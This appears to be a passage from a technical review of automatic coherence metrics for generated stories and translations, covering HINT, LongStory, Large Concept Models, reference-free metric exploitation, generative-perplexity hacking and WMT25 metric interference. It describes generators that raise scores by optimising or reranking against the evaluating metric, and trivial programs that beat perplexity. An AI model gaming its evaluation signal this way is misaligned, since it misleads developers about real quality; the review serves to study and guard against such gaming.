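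A generator that writes only conventional stories can outscore the corpus without being more coherent. In the constructed example with models A and B, 92% of the real texts are coherent, and the real texts average 0.86. A generator with the same share of coherent texts, all of them conventional, would average 0.87. The difference is small because only 3% of the real texts are unusual. Unusual stories would also be rare in many real corpora, so the average human score is weak evidence of how a classifier scores them, even if it scores them far too low.

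Guan and colleagues still consider the metric meaningful for comparing models of similar diversity, and their figures give this some support. HINT's distinct-4 is almost the same as BART's, so less varied wording can't explain why HINT scored 0.071 higher on relatedness. But distinct-4 counts sequences of words, so two generators with the same value could differ in how conventional their plots are.

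The relatedness classifier also doesn't seem to penalise repetition much, probably because its training examples didn't include stories damaged by repeating text. About 25% of HINT's stories repeated a four-word sequence, compared with 6% of the human stories.

### Substituted sentences and shuffled sentences

Two variants of HINT also scored higher than the human stories on relatedness, but no generator scored higher than the human stories on order. This fits the argument that a classifier can't use content to tell real texts from shuffled copies of them, but can to some extent when the corrupted examples contain substitutions.

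The pattern has other plausible explanations, so it doesn't prove the argument. HINT may be worse than people at ordering events. Misspellings and rare words could also lower the relatedness score of the human stories, since a word that looks out of place is a sign of substitution. UNION, which learned partly from substituted words, reacted strongly to typing errors in the OpenMEVA tests. People who write stories for pay make such errors, and a generator that favours probable words probably makes fewer. One could separate these explanations by correcting the spelling in the human stories and scoring them again.

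### HINT had practised on similar damage

HINT's training used a signal much like that of the classifiers. Guan and colleagues continued training BART on BookCorpus, a collection of books, and added two tasks to the usual next-word prediction. In one, the model predicted how similar any two sentences of a text were, with another model's similarity scores as the correct answers. In the other, it judged whether two sentences were in the right order.

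Half of the texts for this stage were human-written and half were damaged. The damaged ones had a repeated sentence, a sentence from another text, or a shuffled order, in equal proportions. HINT was trained on next-word prediction with only the human texts, on the similarity task with all the texts, and on the order task with the human and shuffled texts. So it learned to represent the kinds of difference that the classifiers were later used to detect.

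Their other results help show how much the extra tasks contributed. The same additional training on books, but without either task, raised BART's relatedness score from 0.916 to 0.937 and its order score from 0.816 to 0.847. Adding both tasks raised the scores further, to 0.987 and 0.882. The tasks therefore account for about 70% of the total gain in relatedness and about half of the gain in order. Training BART on the tasks only while it was being trained on ROCStories also helped, raising its relatedness score to 0.968.

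There are two ways to read these gains. Learning to notice unrelated sentences may have taught HINT to write fewer of them, which was the purpose of the tasks. Or it may have taught HINT to avoid whatever looks like a substitution to a classifier, including coherent but surprising turns. The scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because both would raise them. (HINT did not train on the classifiers' scores themselves, which would be a more direct way of optimising the metric.)

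### Readers agreed with the ranking of the generators

Human judgements support the more favourable reading. For each of 200 story openings, three readers compared HINT's story with BART's. By majority vote, HINT's was more coherent in 54.5% of pairs and less coherent in 11.0%, and the rest were ties. So the classifiers ranked these two generators correctly.

The readers also marked specific faults. The next table compares the classifiers' scores with the percentage of stories in which at least two of three readers found unrelated content or events in the wrong order.

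| Generator | Relatedness score | Unrelated content | Order score | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | 0.987 | 13.5% | 0.882 | 18.8% |
| HINT without the order task | 0.978 | 15.5% | 0.864 | 42.0% |
| HINT without the similarity task | 0.970 | 29.0% | 0.873 | 20.5% |
| BART with more training on books | 0.947 | 38.5% | 0.842 | 46.0% |
| HINT without either task | 0.937 | 48.5% | 0.847 | 49.0% |
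| BART | 0.916 | 48.0% | 0.816 | 43.5% |

On relatedness, the classifier and the readers ranked the generators almost identically. The rankings differed only on the last two, which the readers found about equally faulty. On order, the rankings matched for the best three generators but put the other three in opposite orders. Leaving out a task also had the effect one would expect if the tasks improve the stories themselves. For instance, readers found more than twice as many stories with events in the wrong order when the order task was left out.

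The relatedness classifier was much less successful at recognising faulty stories. If the 200 stories are typical of HINT's output, the 13.5% with unrelated content must average at least 0.90, even if every other story scored 1. By the same calculation, the 48% of BART's stories with unrelated content average at least 0.82. The classifier gave high scores to most of the stories that readers found faulty, and it ranked the generators well only because the small differences between their scores put them in the right order.

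None of this settles whether HINT's stories deserved a higher relatedness score than the human ones, because readers didn't compare the two. They saw human stories only next to deliberately damaged ones, as a check on their attention. Guan and colleagues rejected the 21% of assignments in which the worker didn't find the human story more coherent or marked no errors in the damaged one. They report no error rates for the human stories. If readers had found unrelated content in fewer than 13.5% of the human stories, the classifier's ranking of HINT above people would be wrong.

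The paper also reports no relatedness or order scores for WritingPrompts, because satisfactory classifiers were difficult to train on its longer and more varied stories. The human stories in that corpus had a distinct-4 of 0.928, while no generator exceeded 0.313. Any reward for generic stories might have mattered more there.

### Human stories as a test of the metric

*HINT*'s authors treated the human score as a reference point, and other researchers have made more systematic use of such scores. Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle (2024), in *Not (yet) the whole story*, argue that metrics for stories about photographs need to be run on human stories too, since nobody knows in advance how high a good story should score. They measure the distance between the score of a machine-written story and that of a human story about the same photographs:

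d = |C(human) − C(model)|

A generator is then penalised for scoring above the human story as well as below it. This removes the incentive to write stories that are safer than any person's, but it also penalises a story that really is more coherent than the human one.

One published comparison of story generators measures coherence with a sentence-order classifier trained on VIST and ROCStories. In one example, about people roasting hot dogs around a fire, the human story scores 0.993 and the story by LLaVA, a general-purpose model not trained on VIST for this task, scores 0.999. Readers also compared human stories with 100 stories from each of the two best generators, LLaVA and an improved version of an older one. They still preferred the human story in 46% to 57% of cases and the machine-written one in only 6% to 17%. However, they judged overall quality, and some cared about emotion and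 creativity, so their preferences don't show that the coherence scores were wrong.

*Storyfier* (2023), a study of generated stories for vocabulary learning, comes closer to testing coherence itself. Its automatic measure gave human-written and machine-written stories similar coherence scores, but readers of 20 pairs rated the human-written stories significantly more coherent. An automatic score can miss a difference that readers notice, even when it doesn't rank the machine-written stories higher.

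When human stories do score best, researchers may take this as a sign that the metric works. *Automated Story Generation as Question-Answering* (2021) used a measure on which lower values mean more coherence. The median was 0.26 for human stories from ROCStories and 0.427 and 0.508 for two generators, which the paper calls the expected result. The same result from a coherence classifier would be weak evidence that the classifier works, because unseen human stories from the corpus it was trained on should score well whether it has learned coherence or resemblance to that corpus. A result like HINT's is more informative because it needs an explanation.

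Without a human score, researchers have to judge from the stories whether a high score is deserved. *SCO-VIST* (2024) compares 13 generators, including seven variants of its own, using the coherence score from *RoViST*. Two of its variants scored highest, at 75.5 and 75.9 out of 100, with stories of about 40 words. The other five scored 71.9 to 73.9 with about 50 words. The paper suggests that this could be because "it is often easier to stay coherent with shorter generic sentences". Length can't be the whole explanation, since an older generator whose stories averaged only 32 words scored 65.1. Readers strongly preferred a variant that scored 72.8 to three older generators that scored 57 to 60, so the large differences were probably real. But readers didn't judge the two variants with shorter stories, so it's still doubtful whether those deserved their lead.

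### LongStory and a classifier of paragraphs

*LongStory* (Park, Yang and Jung, 2023) scored stories with a GPT-2 classifier trained to tell two consecutive paragraphs from two randomly chosen ones. Human stories scored well above those from every generator. The table shows the classifier's average scores, from 0 to 100, for stories of different lengths. LongStory is the paper's own generator, and Plotmachine is an older one that also writes paragraph by paragraph.

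| Paragraphs | People | LongStory | GPT-2 | Plotmachine | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.6 | 65.1 | 63.1 | 60.2 | 54.9 |
| 10 | 80.4 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 64.2 | 60.5 |
| 20 | 80.1 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 61.4 |
| 30 | 80.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 63.2 | 61.7 |
| 50 | 78.1 | 63.7 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 66.7 |

Human stories lead by at least 10 points at every length, so this classifier didn't score generic machine-written stories above human ones. That doesn't rule out the bias, for the reason already given. Park and colleagues don't say which stories the paragraph pairs came from. If they came from the three collections used to train the generators, the human test stories came from the same source as the classifier's positive examples, which gave them an advantage.

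The differences between the generators are harder to trust. GPT-2 scores higher than BART at every length, but the classifier is itself a GPT-2 model, and text written by GPT-2 might have statistical patterns that such a classifier scores more highly. However, LongStory is built on BART and scores higher than GPT-2 at five paragraphs, so a BART-based model doesn't always score lower. The study didn't test for an effect of the shared model, which would require scoring the same stories with a classifier based on a different model.

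Repetition may also have affected the ranking. BART's score rises by almost 7 points between 5 and 30 paragraphs, while the human score falls by about 2. At 30 paragraphs, a measure of four-word overlap between the paragraphs of a story is 0.55 for BART's stories and 0.11 for human ones. Paragraphs that share many phrases look related, so a classifier trained to distinguish real pairs from random ones could score repetition as coherence.

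Park and colleagues trained versions of LongStory on one collection and tested them on another, and the amount of training data explains the results better than a mismatch between collections. On WritingPrompts, the version trained on all three collections scored 65.8, while versions trained only on Reedsy Prompts or only on book chapters scored 38.6 and 43.8. A classifier that rewards resemblance to a corpus would produce such drops, but the version trained only on WritingPrompts lost just 1.9 points on book chapters and 4.6 on Reedsy Prompts. WritingPrompts has 300,000 stories, compared with 68,000 and 12,000 documents in the other two collections.

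The paper reports no reader ratings, so it can't show whether the classifier ranked the generators correctly. GPT-2 leads LongStory by only 0.1 to 1.3 points at 10, 20 and 30 paragraphs, and any of these effects could reverse a lead that small.

### Large Concept Models and a borrowed classifier

Researchers can avoid sharing a corpus between generators and classifier by using a classifier that others have trained on different texts. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta did this in *Large Concept Models* (2024). Their models predict a list of numbers that represents the whole next sentence, instead of one word at a time, and a separate decoder turns the numbers into words. They fine-tuned several versions on stories and scored the output with the classifier that Jwalapuram and colleagues had trained on news articles and shuffled copies of them.

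The simplest version scored 0.482. It learned to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the correct next sentence, so when several continuations are plausible, it tends to predict their average, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. Two versions that choose from a learned set of codes scored 0.704 and 0.847, and two that gradually refine random noise scored 0.938 and 0.968. A small Llama model that writes word by word in the usual way scored 0.984.

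The large differences are believable, since averaging sentences should produce incoherent stories. The ranking also mostly matches another measure, which uses GPT-2 to estimate how much the preceding text helps predict each new sentence. But Barrault and colleagues note that the versions that score highest on that measure also paraphrase the preceding text more, so part of their advantage may come from repetition.

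The small differences at the top are less reliable, partly because of how the researchers rescaled the scores. The classifier's raw score f can be any number, and they converted it with

score = sigmoid(f / 3)

The researchers divided f by 3 so that clearly incoherent documents would score near 0 and clearly coherent ones near 1. For a single story, raising f from 10.2 to 12.4 moves the score only from 0.968 to 0.984, while the same increase from 0 moves it from 0.50 to 0.68. Differences between good stories therefore almost disappear from the score. The researchers' conclusion that their two best versions were "on par" with the small Llama depends on this scaling.

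The table contains no score for human stories, so it can't show whether machine-written text outscores them. No human stories existed for the same prompts because the fine-tuning stories came from Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written texts. The table also can't show a bias towards the generators' own corpus, because the classifier's real texts came from newspapers. The classifier might still favour stories structured like news reports, but the paper doesn't test this.

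The paper's results on summaries include human text, which sometimes scores lower than model text. On XSum, a set of short news summaries, a classifier that judges whether the article supports everything in the summary gave human summaries 0.352 and summaries from three large language models 0.546 to 0.687. Barrault and colleagues suggest that such metrics may be biased towards text from language models. However, the low human score may also be accurate, because journalists' summaries can contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't mention. As with HINT, a low human score suggests a possible bias, but readers have to check whether the score is wrong.

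Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences between similar models in *SONAR-LLM*. They retrained two of Meta's designs and an ordinary language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had GPT-4o rate the results. The ordinary model scored 8.1 for coherence, a noise-refining model 2.9, and the model that minimises squared distance 1.3. The order is the same as in Meta's table, which makes it more likely that the borrowed classifier ranked these designs correctly. The noise-refining model was far from on par with the ordinary one, but this study used smaller models and different training texts, so the wider gap could come from the models as well as from the judge.

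## What happens when models are trained or selected with the same signal

HINT was trained on damaged text resembling its classifiers' training examples, but never on their scores. A developer can use a coherence score more directly to pick the best of several outputs, to choose training texts, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model until its output scores higher. If the score includes even a small bonus for conventional text, each of these uses favours more conventional output, along with any real gain in coherence. Measuring the result with the same score then counts both changes as progress.

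### How much of a selected gain is real

Write the metric as

M = C + B

where C is coherence and B is a bonus for resembling the training corpus. The logit of an ideal coherence classifier has roughly this form, because the logarithm turns the two factors of its density ratio, coherence and content, into a sum.

Suppose C and B are independent and normally distributed across a generator's outputs. Selecting outputs with a high M raises both. The share of the gain in M that is real coherence is

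var(C) / (var(C) + var(B))

which is the slope of the line that best predicts C from M.

If C and B both have a standard deviation of 1, M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 independent draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so taking the best of 16 outputs raises M by about 2.5 but C by only about 1.25. A second generator, whose developer doesn't select, might produce outputs that are 1.5 more coherent than the first generator's unselected outputs. The second generator's outputs would score 1.5 and the first generator's selected outputs 2.5, even though the second generator's outputs are more coherent by about 0.25.

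With 1,000 candidates instead of 16, M rises by about 4.6 and C by about 2.3, so the score overstates the gain in coherence by 2.3 instead of 1.25. The overstatement could be larger in practice, because once several candidates are fully coherent, further search can only raise B. C's share of the gain in M also falls as generators improve and their outputs differ less in coherence. If the standard deviation of C is 0.5, that share is only a fifth.

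A negative correlation between C and B makes selection less useful still. The share becomes

(var(C) + cov(C, B)) / (var(C) + var(B) + 2 cov(C, B))

If both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is −0.5, half of the gain in M is still a gain in coherence, but M varies less, so choosing the best of 16 raises C by only 0.88. If B has a standard deviation of 2 and the correlation is −0.6, M rises by about 2.8 while C falls by about 0.2. Selection lowers coherence whenever the correlation is below −SD(C)/SD(B). This could happen with a generator that attaches a stock happy ending to any story, as in the one about Anna's puppy.

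### A metric that is also a generator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general argument. A text generator assigns scores to possible outputs y for an input x and searches for the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric also assigns a score to y using only x and y. The metric is therefore itself a generation model, and its ideal output is

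ŷ = argmax M(x, y), taken over all possible texts y

Finding ŷ, the output the metric scores highest for prompt x, may take too much computation, but a system that found it would get the best possible score. This doesn't apply to a reference-based metric, because the generator doesn't have the reference when it writes. A coherence classifier that reads only the story doesn't even use x, so repeating one top-scoring story for every prompt would get the highest possible average.

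Deutsch and colleagues tested how easily a developer could exploit this, using three metrics and a different search method for each:

- Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. They simply ran that model as a translator, with beam search, which extends the most probable partial translations word by word.
- QuestEval scores a summary by generating questions from the article and the summary and checking how many of them the other text answers. They built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever sentence of the article raised the score most.
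- COMET-QE predicts human ratings of a translation from the source text and the translation. They had an existing system produce several candidates and kept the one with the highest score, a method called reranking.

The search produced the highest score of any system in every language pair and both collections of summaries. From German to English, reranking reached a COMET-QE score of 0.478, which is 38% above 0.347, the highest score of any system in a 2019 competition.

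Reference-based metrics often rated these outputs as average or worse. The summaries optimised for QuestEval were among the worst in one collection by ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a human summary. One optimised output translated a German sentence about a man with a bad hangover as "he has only one powerful cat", because *Kater* can mean "hangover" or "tomcat". Prism-src scored this translation −0.4 and the correct human translation −1.6, where higher is better.

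No readers rated the optimised outputs, and the reference-based metrics have their own faults. The evidence that the scores are easy to raise is therefore stronger than the evidence of how bad the outputs were.

### QuestEval and the data it shared with the summarisers

QuestEval, which scores summaries using weighted questions, is a close parallel to a coherence classifier that shares a training corpus with the generators. The model that sets the weights was trained on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with human summaries, to predict whether a human summary would answer a given question. The summarisers were trained on the same collection. In two test collections, one with 16 summarisers and the other with 25, nearly all of the summarisers scored higher than the human summaries.

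A model trained on human summaries can favour machine-written ones. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that this happens because the model scores summaries using much the same signals that summarisation systems use to write them. Suppose most summaries of crime reports in the collection give the suspect's age. The weighting model learns to reward including the age, and the summarisation systems learn to include it. A journalist's summary that omits it for a good reason then scores lower. Machine summaries can thus follow a collection's patterns more consistently than the human summaries in it.

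The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of the shared data, which would require retraining the weighting model on other summaries. It also assumes that the human summaries were better. Machine summaries that copy whole sentences from the article might do well because copied wording makes the questions easier to answer.

Prism-src showed a similar bias, scoring only one German-to-English system below the human translations. COMET-QE seemed less affected, which Deutsch and colleagues attribute to its training on human judgements, including ratings of human translations. But after reranking, it still scored machine translations well above the human ones. Training on human ratings may reduce a metric's initial bias without making the metric safe to optimise.

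A further experiment used each metric's highest-scoring output in place of the human reference. Systems' average similarity to that output correlated strongly with the metric's scores for them, at an average of 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that such a metric penalises any system that improves on the metric's own model. High correlations alone don't prove this, since good systems may resemble both the highest-scoring output and each other. Earlier work by Agrawal and colleagues had found no evidence that resemblance to Prism-src's output distorted its rankings.

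*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that an automatic metric gave translations people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3, while machine translations that people had corrected averaged 1.3, the best of any entry. The corrected translations may rank higher because they are more polished or because the metric favors machine-written wording. Only human judgements could show which.

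### Gaming generative perplexity

Perplexity is also a reference-free metric, and developers of diffusion language models rely on it heavily. These models refine a whole passage in steps, which makes it impractical to compute the probability they assign to a given text. Developers instead measure generative perplexity, which is how well GPT-2 predicts samples the model generates.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that this measure rewards a loss of variety. If G is the distribution of the generated texts and R that of the scoring model, each with L tokens (words or pieces of words), then

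L × log(perplexity) = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

KL(G‖R) measures how far the generator departs from the scoring model. The entropy H(G) measures how varied the generated texts are. A generator can therefore lower its perplexity by producing less varied texts.

Suppose there are only three possible texts, each a single token, and the scoring model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A generator that matches these probabilities has a perplexity of 2.8, while one that always writes the first text has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 2.0.

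Franca and Tong extend the argument to every metric that scores texts one at a time and averages the results, as a coherence classifier does.

Researchers usually guard against repetition by also reporting unigram entropy, which is high when a sample uses many different words evenly. To test this safeguard, Franca and Tong wrote four programs that use only counts of words and phrases in a corpus:

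- The periodic program lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, over and over, so every output is identical.
- The mirror program draws common tokens at random for the first half of a text and copies them for the second half.
- The phrase bank joins randomly chosen five-token phrases from the 5,000 most frequent.
- The random program draws every token independently from the 64 most common.

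The table compares them with some trained diffusion models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. MAUVE here runs from near 0 to 1, where 1 means a close match to human text.

| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic program | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
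| Mirror program | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 5.52 | 0.871 |
| Random program | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |

A list of common words had lower perplexity than every trained model except CoBit-M, and higher unigram entropy than human text. On a second corpus, LM1B, a 64-token version of the list had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human text and 72.1 for the best trained model.

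These programs show that cheating is easy, but they aren't evidence that anyone has cheated. The results for trained models suggest that developers could exploit the same weakness unintentionally. CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity of the 12 trained generators but came last when Franca and Tong averaged its ranks on six measures of distance from human text. It came ninth in a small comparison by human raters. RePlaid, whose perplexity was higher at 70.6, came second on the distance measures. For CoBit-M and another model, ELF-B, more refinement steps lowered the perplexity but moved the output further from human text. CoBit-M's samples became more alike, and ELF-B's repeated more words. A developer who chose the number of steps by perplexity would therefore have chosen output less like human text.

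Franca and Tong recommend reporting judgements of individual texts alongside measures of variety within and between samples, and measures of distance from human text. The variety measures would expose a generator that keeps writing the same high-scoring story. The distance measures, like CHORD's, reward resemblance to a chosen corpus.

### Translation systems tuned and scored with related metrics

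The best recent evidence from real systems comes from machine translation, because researchers in that field regularly compare automatic scores with many human ratings. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for tuning and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones.

In one experiment, researchers trained copies of a small language model on 80,000 translations chosen from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the translations it had selected. Filtering beat random choice on most metrics, so the improvement was probably real, but the scores couldn't show which filter was best.

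Choosing among finished translations had a stronger effect. For each English sentence, Pombal and colleagues generated 20 Chinese translations and chose the one closest to the others according to COMET, a metric that compares a translation with a reference. This method needs no human reference. It raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. People usually rate translations chosen this way as better than ordinary output, so the fall in BLEU doesn't mean that the whole gain was false. But a comparison with human ratings of competition systems confirmed that COMET overstated the gain.

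Pombal and colleagues found that evaluating with a different metric, as many developers do to try to avoid the problem, may not help much if the metrics are related. Selecting with BLEURT, another learned metric, also inflated COMET scores relative to a simple measure of shared character sequences, though less than selecting with COMET itself.

Suppose a second metric is M′ = C + B′, where C, B and B′ each have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between B and B′ is r. By the selection formula, taking the best of 16 by M raises M′ by about 1.25 + 1.25r. If r is 0, M′ rises by 1.25, which is the real gain in coherence. If r is 0.8, it rises by 2.25, which is only slightly less inflated than the 2.5 rise in M. Two coherence classifiers trained on the same real stories could easily have a high r, even if their builders damaged the stories in different ways.

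Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores. They trained a model to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations by systems that hadn't used COMET for selection, and then replaced the suspect scores with the model's predictions. This raised a measure of COMET's agreement with human rankings only from 0.678 to 0.685 among the strongest systems, and made almost no difference over all systems.

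A large public case followed at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT25. Tencent's entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, trained with a reward that Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, give as

r = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek

where XCOMET is a learned metric and DeepSeek a language model acting as a judge. They used this reward to train the translator, and again to train a second model that chose or combined its candidate translations.

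The WMT25 organisers' automatic ranking, AutoRank, averaged five scores, one from a version of XCOMET and two from other language models acting as judges. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that some entrants had optimised for these metrics and that human evaluation would replace the ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in 30 of the 31 language pairs, and *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) announced the result.

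*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), published in November, reports the human results. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, reaching the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. The table compares it with Shy-hunyuan-MT on translation from English. An AutoRank of 1 is best, and the human scores run from 0 to 100.

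| Target language | Shy, AutoRank | Shy, human score | Gemini, AutoRank | Gemini, human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 80.2 | 4.4 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system. It beat Gemini on Chinese and won 10 language pairs among entries restricted to small open models. Kocmi and colleagues say only that its reward may explain the gap between the rankings, but they saw similar gaps for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking.

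The Arabic result probably has another cause as well. Systems often wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and metrics that don't account for the intended language are likely to miss this. Several other systems had equally low human scores. A reward that misses the same mistake doesn't train a system to correct it.

### Diagnosis or measure of progress

Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose how a model behaves, not to measure progress on a task. For example, a researcher can report a summary's perplexity to show how predictable the summary is to a language model. Trying to minimise perplexity would be pointless, because by that measure "the most fluent summarization model is the language model itself". To measure progress, they advise collecting human-written references.

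That advice is hard to follow for stories, since a coherent story may share almost nothing with the reference. Deutsch and colleagues accept that some qualities, such as fluency, don't depend on a reference, and they admit they have no clear alternative for measuring these automatically. Coherence is another such quality. Without an automatic score, a developer comparing hundreds of versions of a generator would need human readers for every comparison.

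Comparing translations with references doesn't remove the problem either. COMET and XCOMET both do this, and their scores still became misleading once developers optimised for them. The more important precaution is to keep the signal used for tuning separate from the one used for evaluation. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), for example, uses one metric to select translations and five others to evaluate them, plus human raters for one language pair.

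By 2026, translation researchers were using reference-free judges more, partly because older metrics had stopped working on good translations. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested metrics on sets of eight Chinese translations from recent systems. The metric with the highest rank correlation with human ratings picked the best translation 14.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. LLM judges picked it up to 22.2% of the time. *North Small Translate* (2026) uses an LLM judge without references for the same reason, and *Hy-MT3* (2026) scores one of its test sets without references because none exist.

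Text can also be selected to score well with these judges. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose their final translations, some of which it had also written. Evaluating those translations with the same model would repeat the mistake of scoring text with the signal used to select it. LLM judges also tend to favour text from their own model family.

A developer could use a coherence classifier for diagnosis by sorting a generator's stories by score and reading the lowest-scoring ones. Stories that contradict themselves reveal a fault in the generator. But if the stories are odd yet coherent, the fault is in the classifier, and using its score as a reward would train the generator to stop writing them.

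## Checking the ranking with automatic judges that were held out

A researcher who doubts a classifier's ranking of generators can score the same outputs with a second automatic judge. This helps only if the second judge doesn't have the classifier's faults. A held-out judge shares neither training text nor training signal with the generators or the classifier under test, so there are four possible overlaps to check.

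| What the judge might share | How the classifier's error can return |
|---|---|
| Training text | The same kinds of coherent text are missing from both judges' examples |
| Kind of corruption | Both judges learn the same shortcut, such as looking for a typical opening sentence |
| Underlying pretrained model | Both judges inherit the same gaps, and may favour text written by that model |
| Use in training or selecting the generators | The outputs already exploit the judge's mistakes |

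A judge can avoid one kind of overlap with the classifier it is checking and still have another. For example, a classifier trained on shuffled legal documents shares no training text with one trained on shuffled ROCStories, but both could rely on typical openings.

A model's name does not always show which pretrained model it was built on. One model in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* is a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so it is tied to two families. The training text is even harder to identify, because developers often keep it secret. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) tested whether the stories in WritingPrompts were probably in the training data of five language models. They examined the 20% of tokens to which a model gave the lowest probability, since text from the training data should contain fewer very unlikely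 tokens. The test flagged between 0.8% and 10.1% of 1,000 stories, and they concluded that the collection was probably not in the models' training data.

That conclusion is weak for two of the models. In a test of separating books in a common training collection from books published in 2023 or later, the same method scored 51% and 55% for these models, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Retraining the classifier on an unrelated corpus

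The simplest check changes the classifier's real texts and nothing else:

1. Choose a corpus from a different source, with texts of about the same length and form as the generators' outputs.
2. Damage these texts with the original program and use them to train the same pretrained encoder with the same settings.
3. Train several copies on each corpus with different random seeds, to see how much the ranking varies by chance.
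4. Score the same outputs with every copy and compare the rankings.

In the constructed example with models A and B, model A wrote only conventional stories and averaged 0.77. Model B was more coherent, but half of its stories were unusual, and it averaged 0.61. Suppose the new corpus is more varied, again with invented numbers:

| Kind of text | Share of real texts | Share of corrupted examples | Score |
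|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, coherent | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Unusual, coherent | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Conventional, incoherent | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Unusual, incoherent | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Model A now averages 0.76 and model B 0.85, so the ranking reverses.

If the ranking stays the same, the winner's lead doesn't depend on that particular corpus. It may still depend on something the two corpora share, such as a shortage of flashbacks, or on a shortcut that the damage creates in both. Repeating the check with a different kind of damage, and then with a different encoder, would test those possibilities.

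If the ranking changes more than it does between copies of the classifier trained on the same corpus, at least one of the rankings is distorted, because the outputs and their coherence haven't changed. But the new ranking isn't necessarily the right one. The new corpus has its own conventions, and a classifier trained on newspapers might mark down stories told in dialogue. The new classifier may also be worse at judging this kind of text. In the OpenMEVA tests, training UNION on WritingPrompts instead of ROCStories halved its agreement with readers on stories from generators trained on ROCStories. Deciding between the two rankings takes outside evidence, such as readers' ratings or controlled edits.

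Summarisation research offers some direct evidence that a shared corpus can affect a ranking. In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) studied metrics that score a summary by its probability under a language model. Metrics fine-tuned on one collection of summaries tended to rank generators fine-tuned on the same collection higher. Metrics built on T5 and fine-tuned on XSum scored summaries from BART models fine-tuned on XSum above those from ordinary T5 models, even when the articles came from another collection, CNN/DailyMail. Here, sharing fine-tuning data mattered more than sharing a pretrained model. Length probably explains part of the effect, because these metrics gave short summaries higher scores, but brevity is itself a convention of XSum, whose summaries are one sentence long.

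### Asking a language model from another family

An LLM judge from another model family can avoid relying on either the corrupted examples used to train the classifier or the classifier's pretrained model. The researcher gives the judge two outputs for the same prompt, without naming the generators, and asks which is more coherent. The researcher should define coherence for the judge and tell it to ignore originality and style. The researcher then repeats the question with the outputs in the opposite order, because some judges may favour whichever text comes first. An output wins only if the judge chooses it both times, and any other result counts as a tie.

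Suppose the judge compares 200 pairs and, in 80 of them, changes its choice when the order of the two texts is swapped. Of the remaining 120, it prefers model B in 75 and model A in 45. If the judge had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The result would contradict a classifier that ranks A first, though it could still reflect a bias of the judge. If the judge changes its choice in nearly every pair, its choices provide little evidence about whether the models differ.

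The same caution applies whenever a judge finds no difference. *An Information-Geometric Justification for Composite Coherence in Event-Based Narrative Extraction* (Keith-Norambuena, 2026) compared formulas for linking news articles or research papers into storylines. An LLM judge found no statistically significant difference in quality between the storylines. Either they were about equally good or the judge wasn't sensitive enough to tell them apart.

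Control pairs can help separate these explanations. The researcher adds pairs made of a story and a copy containing one contradiction, and counts how often the judge picks the original. A judge that often fails on these pairs isn't reliable enough to compare two good generators. Pairs of conventional and unusual stories that readers rated equally coherent would show whether the judge also has the classifier's suspected bias.

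### Comparing equally typical outputs

A third check keeps the original classifier but compares the generators only on outputs that resemble the corpus to the same degree. It uses two measures of typicality. The first is the average log-probability of a text's L tokens under a language model trained on the corpus:

likelihood(x) = (1/L) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

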